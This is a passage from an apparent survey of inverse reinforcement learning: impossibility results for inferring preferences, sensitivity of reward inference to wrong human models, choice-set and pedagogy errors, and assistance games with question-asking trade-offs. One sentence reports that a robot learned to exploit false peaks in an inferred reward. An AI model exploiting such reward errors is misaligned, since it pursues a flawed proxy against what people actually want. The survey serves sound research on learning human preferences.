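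Armstrong and Mindermann's best reply is that the sensible pair contains information that the behaviour doesn't. It implies a mistake of a particular size in every situation, whereas the first two absurd pairs imply no mistakes. That information makes the program longer unless there is a simple way to calculate the mistakes from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. The same NeurIPS reviewer at first called this a strong, unjustified assumption, but found the explanation convincing after the authors responded. It is still a conjecture in the published paper.

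Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the zero-reward pair remains among the simplest even when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. The proof also covers the other two absurd pairs if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. If the planner and the reward function must be equally complex, a new absurd pair could use a fixed policy in half of all situations and reward whatever the person does in the other half.

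### Learning the planner with a neural network

These results apply to an observer that makes no assumptions about how people plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested what an observer could learn with weak assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and then separately tried two further assumptions: that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and that the person is close to optimal.

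The simulated people moved around random 14 × 14 mazes in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. One person planned optimally, one was a naive hyperbolic discounter, one was a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident that her moves would work as intended, and one was underconfident. Each also had a version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule, making 12 in all.

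The observer represented the planner as a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and outputs a policy. When it knew the rewards for 7,000 tasks, it trained the network on those tasks. It then kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward function in each of 1,000 other tasks until the network's output matched the person's policy. When it knew no rewards, it first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the reward functions together to fit the behaviour.

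Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each inferred reward function and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned:

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
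| Learn both together, starting from a random network | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. The gains were largest for people who were both noisy and inconsistent over time. For a naive discounter with Boltzmann noise, learning with known rewards achieved 98.5%, compared with 77.3% under the Boltzmann assumption. For the short-sighted planner without noise, assuming optimality did slightly better than learning.

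But the network was a poor planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning calculation and tested it on the optimal person, it scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Exact planning also beat both learning methods for all five biased people without noise, although it made no allowance for their biases. It failed badly for some of the noisy ones, and its overall average was only 71.9%. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the biases, and recommended a compromise between learning from data and using existing knowledge of human biases.

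The 2.6% result comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because that version of the method predicted behaviour best. In new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, against 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. It was also better at predicting all five biased people whose behaviour had no noise. An engineer who chose between the two versions by their predictions, even in new environments, would have picked the one whose reward functions were almost worthless.

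### Attempts since 2025

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoided the network's poor planning by leaving out the planner and training a network to go directly from behaviour to rewards, using examples where the rewards were known. On the same mazes and 12 simulated people, their method came close to the maximum for every kind of person, and did at least as well as Shah and colleagues' known-rewards method in every case.

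They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm showed where an object should go by reaching towards the place without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average over each attempt, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

In another test, the arm drew circles around the mirror image of its goal. Behaviour alone couldn't identify the goal, and a method that assumed competence would have inferred the wrong place. The network inferred the correct side because it had been given enough examples of this arm circling opposite its goal. The average score was 0.93 with the inferred rewards and 0.96 with the true rewards, where 1 means being at the goal throughout.

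Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with enough data, and a network able to represent the answer, the method finds the average reward under the correct posterior. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result, because the examples provide both the prior and the human model. The method needs many examples, and they must come from the same kind of person and situation as the new behaviour. In the hardest version of the object-moving task, the score was 0.78 with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. Where the labels left gaps, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the robot learned to exploit.

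In these simulations, the researchers knew the true rewards because they had chosen them. To use the method on smokers, they would need a correct record of how much each smoker in a large group valued smoking.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) addresses the other half of the problem, inferring biases when the rewards are known. Its simulated driver pays attention to only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the rest didn't exist. She mostly attends to objects that matter for her plan, but habit also affects what she notices. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice.

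They simulated 1,000 drivers in a small grid world and tried to recover each one's habits. The method worked well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so high that even drivers with a habit of ignoring parked cars usually paid attention to them, so the habit rarely affected what they did. In a realistic simulator with traffic recorded on real roads, the method recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each.

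Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether ordinary IRL could explain the behaviour of a driver who overlooked ice by assuming that the driver liked driving on it. They gave it the true reward function and let it add a bonus for ice, adjust the discount rate and include noise. Even the best fit was too erratic, and it mostly used one of the two ice patches, whereas the driver had used both about equally. So behaviour can rule out a wrong planner if the observer also restricts the possible rewards. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tried to infer rewards and attention together, or tested the method on human drivers.

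### Assumptions that could fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation can't provide. One such assumption is that people are close to optimal, and it made the difference between 2.6% and 86.4% in the maze experiments.

A normative assumption can be quite specific. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that watches someone do a task, then draws her attention to features she seems to have neglected and asks her to show it again. The method assumes that she wants the same thing both times and that only her reliability on each feature changes, so the robot attributes any difference between the demonstrations to attention, not to a change of mind. This is plausible for carrying a cup of coffee, but less so for smoking, where a doctor's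 reminder about the health risks may change what the smoker wants.

Human judgment is another possible source of assumptions. People constantly work out what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone, and a system might learn these from their judgments. But the judgments vary with culture and even with the order of the questions, so the system would partly learn about the judges. If most of the judges disapprove of smoking, it may conclude that smokers want to stop.

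The observer could instead ask the smoker whether she wants to stop, but her answer is also behaviour, so the observer needs a model of why people give such answers. Suppose the observer initially assigns a 50% probability to her wanting to stop. If 90% of smokers who want to stop tell their doctor so, and 30% of those who don't want to stop say the same because they know what the doctor hopes to hear, her saying so raises the probability to 75%. If both groups say it equally often, the probability stays at 50%. The observer can't measure these rates without already knowing which smokers want to stop.

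An observer might also trust the choices people make after long reflection. This would help with someone who has never thought about her habit, but the smoker may have thought about it for years and still smoke.

Looking inside a person's head could reveal things that behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and matches a very confident bet from Bob. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her reward function in one case is exactly the negative of her reward function in the other. If Alice were a computer program, someone could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this check works only if the names of the program's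 parts describe them accurately, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

Paul Christiano had already argued in 2015 that the central difficulty would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. He imagined trying to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given a complete table of what she would do after any possible sequence of observations. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because real observers have much less to work with, and he thought it was far from solved.

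Christiano's reason doesn't depend on measures of simplicity. A perfect model of the smoker can only reproduce what she does. To do better, an assistant needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and that model determines what it will do differently. Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this doesn't show them which decisions are mistakes. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from rationality is any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He adds that if someone found a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what an assistant should pursue.

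He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. The exception doesn't cover designing a city or running a company, because the consequences spread too widely. The mazes and robot arms fit this pattern, since the researchers could define success exactly.

Christiano also suspects that cognitive science may eventually show that the question wasn't well defined. A person might have several sets of preferences and no correct way to combine them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that when such a person has to choose between options she can't rank, her choices look like those of someone who makes random errors, even if she is fully rational. The apparent error rate differs from one pair of options to the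 next. An observer using the Boltzmann model would mistake her conflicting preferences for errors.

In orthonormal (2017), in *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models*, the imagined agent has three rankings of the possible outcomes. It takes an option that at least two of the rankings put first, and otherwise picks at random. Suppose the smoker has three motives like this:

| Motive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
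|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Cigarette | Gum | Nothing |
| Health | Gum | Nothing | Cigarette |
| Thrift | Nothing | Cigarette | Gum |

She will choose a cigarette over gum, gum over nothing, and nothing over a cigarette, with two of her three motives favouring each choice. No single reward function ranks the three options this way. The post suggests a minimum standard for any system that learns from such an agent: it should never bring about an outcome if another achievable outcome is higher in all three rankings. Following that standard would prevent some bad mistakes, but an assistant couldn't use it to decide whether to offer her a cigarette, because each option beats each of the others in at least one ranking.

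## How errors in the human model affect the inferred reward

An observer can't learn the smoker's way of planning from her behaviour alone, so it has to assume one, and the assumption will be at least slightly wrong. If small errors in the human model always led to small errors in the inferred reward function, researchers could make steady progress by improving their models of people. But if a tiny error could reverse the inferred preferences, no realistic model would be safe to rely on. Researchers have proved theorems that support each possibility, differing mainly in which reward functions they allow.

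### Measuring the error

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out which errors an observer can tolerate. In their set-up, a person has a true reward function R, and a true human model g turns it into a policy. The observer assumes a different human model f. It sees the whole policy and picks a reward function R̂ that would produce the same policy under f:

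f(R̂) = g(R)

Skalse and Abate measure how far R̂ is from R by comparing how the two reward functions rank policies. Potential shaping and redistribution don't affect the ranking, so they first replace each reward function with the smallest one that these changes can produce. They then scale both to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from any that doesn't. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated, although two perpendicular ones are 0.71 apart by their formula.

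This distance also limits how much value an assistant can lose by planning with the wrong reward function. As a share of the gap in value between the person's best and worst policies, the loss is at most a constant times the distance.

The assumed model f is *ε-robust* to the true model g if the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one:

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies distance(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

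The full definition also requires f to be equally accurate when it is the correct model, and to be able to explain any policy that g can produce.

### Errors that do little harm

For Boltzmann models, including the entropy version, Skalse and Abate proved that f is ε-robust to the person's actual behaviour g exactly when g matches what f would predict for someone whose reward function is within ε of hers. Suppose a commuter slightly overrates the bus because she remembers one pleasant trip. She behaves like a Boltzmann chooser who likes the bus slightly more, so the inferred reward is wrong by only that small difference. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is usually not robust in this way when ε is small, because it leaves the ranking uncertain even when the model is correct.

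Assuming the wrong noise parameter α only rescales the inferred rewards, so the ranking of policies stays correct however large the error. For example, suppose a commuter's reward is 1 higher for cycling than for taking the bus, and the true α is 1. An observer who assumes α = 2 infers a difference of 0.5, and one who assumes α = 0.5 infers a difference of 2.

This guarantee requires unlimited data. With only a few choices, an observer who overestimates α will be too confident. The guarantee also requires the observer to infer the whole reward function from behaviour. Suppose the observer already knows that the bus is worth 1 to the commuter and a taxi 1.7. If it assumes α = 2, it infers that the bicycle is worth 1.5 instead of 2, and an assistant would wrongly recommend the taxi.

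### Small changes in behaviour

A human model is *continuous* if a small change in the reward function causes only a small change in the policy. Both Boltzmann models are continuous. Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. Even an arbitrarily small change can lead the observer to infer a reward function that ranks policies in the opposite order.

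The proof uses people who are almost indifferent between their options. With α = 1, a commuter who prefers the bicycle to the bus by 0.01 will cycle on 50.25% of mornings, and one who prefers the bus by 0.01 will cycle on 49.75%. If the assumed human model's choice probabilities are off by half a percentage point, the observer can mistake one commuter for the other. Even with a perfect human model, the observer would need about 40,000 mornings before the difference between 50.25% and 50% was as large as one standard error.

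This is less serious than it sounds, because the distance measures the error as a share of the reward at stake. An assistant that gets this commuter's preference backwards leaves her 0.01 worse off each morning. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the problem arises for reward functions close to zero, which are probably rare.

Excluding reward functions with small numbers doesn't solve the problem, because an observer could add the same large shaping term to both commuters' rewards, so that each loves arriving at a café and hates leaving it. The numbers would then be large, but the preference between the bicycle and the bus would still be tiny. A useful restriction would have to set a minimum size for the preferences after removing the shaping.

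### A slightly wrong discount rate

An error in the discount factor can do more damage. Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the worst-case distance between the inferred and true reward functions is at least 0.5. This holds for every human model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including perfect optimality and both Boltzmann models. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

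The café example shows why. A potential Φ at the café adds γ₁Φ on arrival and takes away Φ one step later, which cancels for someone with discount factor γ₁. For someone with discount factor γ₂, the second term shrinks by γ₂ instead, and the café route gains an extra incentive:

γ₁Φ − γ₂Φ = (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ

Nothing in the behaviour limits Φ, so the extra incentive can be as large as one likes, however close the two discount factors are. Here is the advantage of the café route over the direct one when γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.91:

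| Potential Φ at the café | Advantage at γ = 0.9 | Advantage at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.4 | −0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | −9.59 |
| −1,000 | 0.4 | 10.41 |

Suppose five commuters have these reward functions, and all of them have a discount factor of 0.9. They behave identically, so an observer has to draw the same conclusion about all five. But if the observer believes their discount factor is 0.91 and plans for them on that basis, the last two reward functions imply strongly opposed preferences about the café, so no single conclusion can be close to both.

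The general proof makes this exact by using a reward function that consists only of a shaping term, together with its negative. Both lead to the same behaviour at γ₁ but rank policies in opposite orders at γ₂, so the distance between them is 1, and any reward function the observer infers is at least 0.5 from one of them. Planning with the correct discount factor afterwards doesn't help, because the observer may already have chosen a reward function with a large shaping term that cancels only at a discount factor of 0.91.

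People such as students and savers often give up a lot now for a large benefit later, though a potential of 1,000 seems absurd for a café. Giving up 900 now to get 1,000 at the next step has a net value of 0 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.91. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount cover a fairly wide range.

The theorem describes the worst case over all reward functions, so a prior that rules some of them out can make the worst case less severe. If the observer knows that Φ is between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the café's advantage by at most about 0.1, and the observer still infers the commuter's preference correctly. Halving the error in the discount factor halves this maximum change. But as Skalse and Abate point out, the prior must not rule out the true reward function. A modeller who rules out large potentials to protect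 against errors about commuters may also rule out the savers' reward functions.

### A slightly wrong picture of the world

The same limit of 0.5 applies if the observer is even slightly wrong about the transition probabilities, because redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged only under the probabilities it was designed for.

In Skalse and Abate's example, a person moves around a slippery grid. When she tries to go right, she is equally likely to move straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move that goes right and −1 for any move that goes left. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Under both, trying to go right is worth 1 on average, trying to go left is worth −1, and trying to go up or down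 is worth 0, so she behaves the same way. But if the observer believes that the ground isn't slippery, he would expect her to go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

A prior helps here too, because few people value moving diagonally for its own sake. It would help less with a gambler, who may really value the unlikely results of an action very differently from the likely ones.

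### When the error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their observer describes the reward function by parameters θ and picks the values that make the recorded choices most probable. They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the true probability of the person's action to the probability the observer assigned to it. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

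When actions are continuous, such as the position of a dial, a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any record of choices, there is a possible true model, very close to the assumed one, for which the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half its largest possible value. This error can be arbitrarily large if the parameters are unbounded.

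The proof relies on a person with a very unusual bias. Suppose someone can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and an observer sees her choose 1. The observer infers that she likes high settings. She actually likes low ones, but is very strongly drawn to a tiny interval around 1, the setting the observer saw. The interval is so narrow that it barely affects the divergence between the models. Hong and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely in practice, because it has to match the recorded data.

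Their positive result excludes people like this. Under certain conditions,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the models

The average divergence covers only the states the person visits, and only her true reward function. The left side is a squared error, so halving the error may require cutting the divergence to a quarter.

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. As the parameters vary, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has already led someone to prefer it to vanilla, making it even more rewarding must never lead her back to vanilla. For a Boltzmann commuter who cycles with probability p, c can be at most p(1 − p), which is about 0.2 when p is 73% and 0.01 when p is 99%. The bound is therefore about 20 times looser for someone who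 nearly always makes the same choice.

Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor, where γ̂ is the observer's value:

divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ))

With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound is 8.9. The divergence between always taking the same action and choosing at random is only 1.4. The bound shrinks in proportion to the error, but it is not very informative until the error is tiny.

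Skalse and Abate's theorem allows almost no error in the discount factor, while Hong and colleagues give a limit proportional to that error. The results differ partly because Hong and colleagues' formula contains the largest possible reward, whereas Skalse and Abate's proof uses rewards of unlimited size. Hong and colleagues also assume strong log-concavity, which rules out any two parameter settings that differ only by shaping, since both would give the same probabilities and the logarithms couldn't curve between them. This excludes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's proof relies on. Hong and colleagues say they assume a single best-fitting reward function because they regard identifiability as a separate question.

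Skalse and Abate object to this assumption because it is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Two reward functions with tiny values can be very close together yet rank policies in opposite orders, and multiplying a reward function by a thousand moves it far away without changing how it ranks policies. Finally, they call strong log-concavity opaque and criticise Hong and colleagues for not establishing whether it usually holds.

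Hong and colleagues give a simple case where it fails. In a grid of nine squares, going up from the centre is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues then tested whether ordinary biases cause the kind of failure shown in their negative result. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and had to avoid lava. Her moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. She either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too steeply. The observer assumed she did neither and inferred the value of the goal. In all three worlds, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence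 between the observer's model of her and the true one.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their thrusters, and others had not finished learning to fly.

To test real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game and trained a network to imitate their pooled flights. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer started with a model of a near-optimal pilot, into which the researchers gradually mixed the network's behaviour. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the share of human behaviour rose, and they saw no sign that a small remaining error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

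This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The observer had to infer only one number, so few reward functions could fit the behaviour equally well but differ elsewhere. The series of models also progressed directly to the correct one. A researcher who adds a newly discovered bias to a human model has no guarantee that the change makes the whole model more accurate.

### The right kind of bias

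The driving example from Chan and colleagues shows how much an observer can gain from knowing that someone is short-sighted. There were four possible reward functions, so an observer who ignored the driver's behaviour would give the true one a probability of 25%. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the observer typically still gave it 25%. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, and the observer knew this, the observer typically gave it 50%.

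Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. When the biases were modelled correctly, the results differed little from one bias to another compared with the loss from using the wrong model.

However, the observer didn't need to know the exact strength of the bias. In many of the simulations, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Even an observer that got the kind of short-sightedness wrong, confusing a fixed planning horizon with steep discounting, did better than one that treated the person as merely noisy.

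This need not conflict with the theorem about discount factors, because the observer in these simulations considered only 64 reward functions, which leaves little room for large potentials. The results support identifying which biases people have before measuring them precisely, provided the prior already excludes extreme rewards.

### Options the person didn't have

A choice is evidence of a person's preferences only relative to the options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper pack with more peanuts was on the shelf, but she didn't notice its dull packaging. A robot that assumes she considered both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

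In the Boltzmann model, the list of alternatives determines what the observer divides by:

P(choice | R, options) = exp(α × value of the choice) / Σ exp(α × value of each option)

Suppose a shopper either dislikes paying, so that each extra dollar lowers the value she gets by 1, or enjoys paying, so that each extra dollar raises it by 1. The robot initially considers the two equally likely, with α = 1. Her shop sells packs of peanuts for $5 and $6, and she buys the $5 pack.

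| Prices the robot thinks she could choose from | Probability that she dislikes paying |
|---|---|
| $5, $6 (correct) | 73% |
| $3, $4, $5, $6 | 27% |
| $3, $4, $5 | 12% |

Both wrong lists mislead the robot, but the shorter one is worse because it makes her choice look like the most expensive option available, when it was the cheapest.

Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error in four simulated grids containing lava. They measured regret, the value a robot lost compared with one that had the correct list of options. Regret is negative when the wrong list happened to help.

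| Robot's list of options | Who has the best option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Person and robot's list | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Person and robot's list | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Person and robot's list | −0.001 |
| Adds some | Robot's list only | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Robot's list only | 2.06 |

The large figure in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret. The median regret was zero, but the worst case was 24.7. As with the $3, $4 and $5 packs, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot then infers the opposite of what she wants.

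The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same thing from either list, swapping her list with the robot's turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is then zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

They suggest that a robot should assume people have more options rather than fewer, because this makes the last kind of error less likely. They acknowledge that the random lists in the experiment weren't realistic, but a separate test used a plausible human bias. A simulated person took the word "goal" to mean that her route had to end there, so she never considered a route that avoided the lava completely. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected that route, and therefore inferred a badly wrong reward function.

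### People who are trying to teach

Someone who knows a robot is watching may act differently in order to be understood. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares *literal* people, who simply pursue their reward, with *pedagogic* people, who choose actions that teach the robot what the reward is.

In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and has to infer whether walking on the grass is fine too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts at even odds and sees someone walk on the pavement, it puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at 67% if it assumes the person is literal, and at 100% if it assumes the person is pedagogic.

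If the robot doesn't know which kind of person it is watching, the literal reading is the safer error. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ the robots that assume each of them. If U is the payoff that the person and the robot share, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

R₁ is by definition the best robot for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with the literal robot, R₀, can't help. A pedagogic person does at least as well with R₀ as a literal person does, because she teaches in order to help that robot. R₀ is the best robot for a literal person, so replacing it with R₁ can't help either. So a robot that takes a teacher literally never does worse than a robot that looks for lessons in ordinary behaviour. The second step could fail if people are bad at teaching.

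Milli and Dragan checked this with earlier recordings of 60 people crossing grids of coloured tiles, where each of three colours could be safe or lose them points. Some participants only had to score well, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. As the proof predicts, the robot did worse when it assumed that people who only wanted to score well were teaching than when it made the opposite mistake. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, a robot that assumed they only wanted to score well did at least as well as one that assumed they were teaching.

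Part of the reason is that the pedagogic model better described only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the drop was too small to explain the result with real people, who must also have departed from the model in unidentified ways. A simpler model may be safer because a robot using it infers less from details it might misinterpret.

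### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to fix the pedagogic robot by giving it a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. In the maze experiments described earlier, the network that predicted behaviour best also inferred almost worthless rewards.

A model can provably predict behaviour better and still infer preferences worse. In one example, three of nine shoppers prefer apples and six prefer peaches. Two of the apple lovers buy apples and one buys a mixed box. Four of the peach lovers buy peaches and two buy mixed boxes. In model A, both groups buy mixed boxes a third of the time, which matches the record. In model B, peach lovers wrongly buy mixed boxes two-thirds of the time, so the recorded purchases have a quarter of the probability they have under model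 A.

Anyone who buys only apples or only peaches is easy to classify under either model, so the models give different results only for people who buy mixed boxes. If the observer starts with even odds, seeing a mixed box leaves them at 50:50 under model A but shifts them to two to one in favour of peaches under model B. Two of the three people who bought mixed boxes did prefer peaches, so the observer does better with model B.

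Model B leads to better inferences here, despite being the less accurate human model, because the prior is wrong. The observer assumes even odds, but twice as many people in the group prefer peaches, and model B's error happens to compensate. With prior odds of two to one in favour of peaches, the observer does better with model A. A researcher who replaces model B with model A without correcting the prior will therefore infer people's preferences less accurately, even though the human model has improved.

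## Acting while the preferences are still uncertain

An assistant that isn't sure what someone wants can wait to see what she does next, keep several options open, or ask her, instead of acting on its best guess. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about planning for the average reward doesn't cover these alternatives, because it applies only to an assistant that will learn nothing more while it acts.

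### One reward function, two players

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied an assistant that can see everything a person does except her goal, such as which folder she is trying to reach on her computer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this from goals to reward functions in general. Their game works like this:

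1. Chance picks a starting state and the reward parameters θ. The person sees θ and the assistant doesn't, but both know the prior.
2. The person and the assistant each choose an action.
3. Both receive the reward R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ), and the state changes.
4. They go back to step 2.

A robot can share a person's reward function without sharing their tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that sees people reaching for coffee every morning should help them get coffee, not want coffee itself.

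In the full game, the person can adapt to the assistant, for example by acting in a way that teaches it what she wants. Fern and colleagues instead fixed the human model in advance, so the assistant faces a POMDP in which the person is part of the environment. The assistant can see the state of the world but not θ, which never changes. It updates its posterior over θ after each of the person's actions, and its own actions now affect what evidence it gets. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's posterior, so the assistant doesn't need to remember anything else about the past.

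### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an assistant has a guess about what someone wants. Acting on the guess gains 1 if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. Doing nothing gains 0. The assistant can also ask her, which costs 0.1 for the interruption, and then act only if the guess was right. If p is the probability that the guess is right, then

value of acting = p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

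value of asking = p − 0.1

At p = 80%, acting is worth 0.4 and asking is worth 0.7. The two are equal at 95%, so the assistant should act without asking only if it is more than 95% sure.

An overconfident assistant will therefore skip questions it should ask. For the person who walked to work by route A out of habit, the correct probability that she preferred A was 73%, but an observer with the wrong human model put it at 98%. At 98%, acting seems worth 0.94 and asking 0.88, so the assistant acts. At the correct 73%, acting is worth only 0.19 and asking 0.63, so the assistant should have asked, and her answer would have corrected the error.

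Asking is still worthwhile if her answers are unreliable, though less so. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking at p = 80% is worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.58, and the assistant should stop asking once p reaches about 89% instead of 95%.

A question is worth more if the answer will be useful again. Suppose the same decision will come up ten times, and the assistant gets no other feedback. At p = 97%, acting on the guess every time is worth 9.1, while asking once and remembering the answer is worth 9.6. The assistant should then ask unless it is more than 99.5% sure. To work this out, it has to plan for what it will know later as well as what it will do.

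### Why exact planning is out of reach

A complete plan must specify what the assistant will do after everything it might observe. If the person can do one of two things at each step, there are about a million possible histories after 20 steps. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete even when the effects of actions are certain. PSPACE-complete problems are widely believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. The proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's behaviour reveals almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help, so typical cases may be easier.

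Planning for both players adds another difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a single planner can solve the game as a POMDP, but at each step it has to choose what the person would do under every possible θ. With five actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. The method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational. It made larger games solvable, but the planner still has to work with every belief the assistant might come to hold.

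Most assistants therefore use approximations. A common one, called QMDP, works out how good each action would be if the assistant knew the goal, and then averages over the goals:

value of an action = Σ P(goal) × Q(action, if the goal were known from the next step on)

QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one step, so the assistant never has a reason to give up reward for information. In the example with p = 80%, QMDP assigns asking a value of 0.7. But if the assistant can also wait without losing reward, QMDP assigns waiting a value of 0.8, because it assumes that the assistant will soon know the answer, and so the assistant waits. If the person does nothing informative, the assistant makes the same calculation at the next step and waits again.

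QMDP works better when people reveal their goals just by pursuing them. Fern and colleagues tested this kind of planning with 12 students in a game where the player walks through a grid of rooms and the assistant opens doors. The better of two versions cut the number of actions by 55%. Opening doors at random would have cut it by about 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut it by 78%.

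In a game like this, a wrong guess does no harm because the player can ignore the open door. Fern and colleagues proved that a simple rule works well in such cases, provided the person always accepts help that suits her goal. The assistant offers the help that suits the most probable set of remaining goals, and each offer she turns down at least halves the total prior probability of the goals that remain. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most nine wrong offers.

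Searching a few steps ahead can recover some of the value of information, but the computation required grows exponentially with the depth of the search. In simulations of the door game, the deepest search raised the savings from 54% to 62%, while the time per action rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

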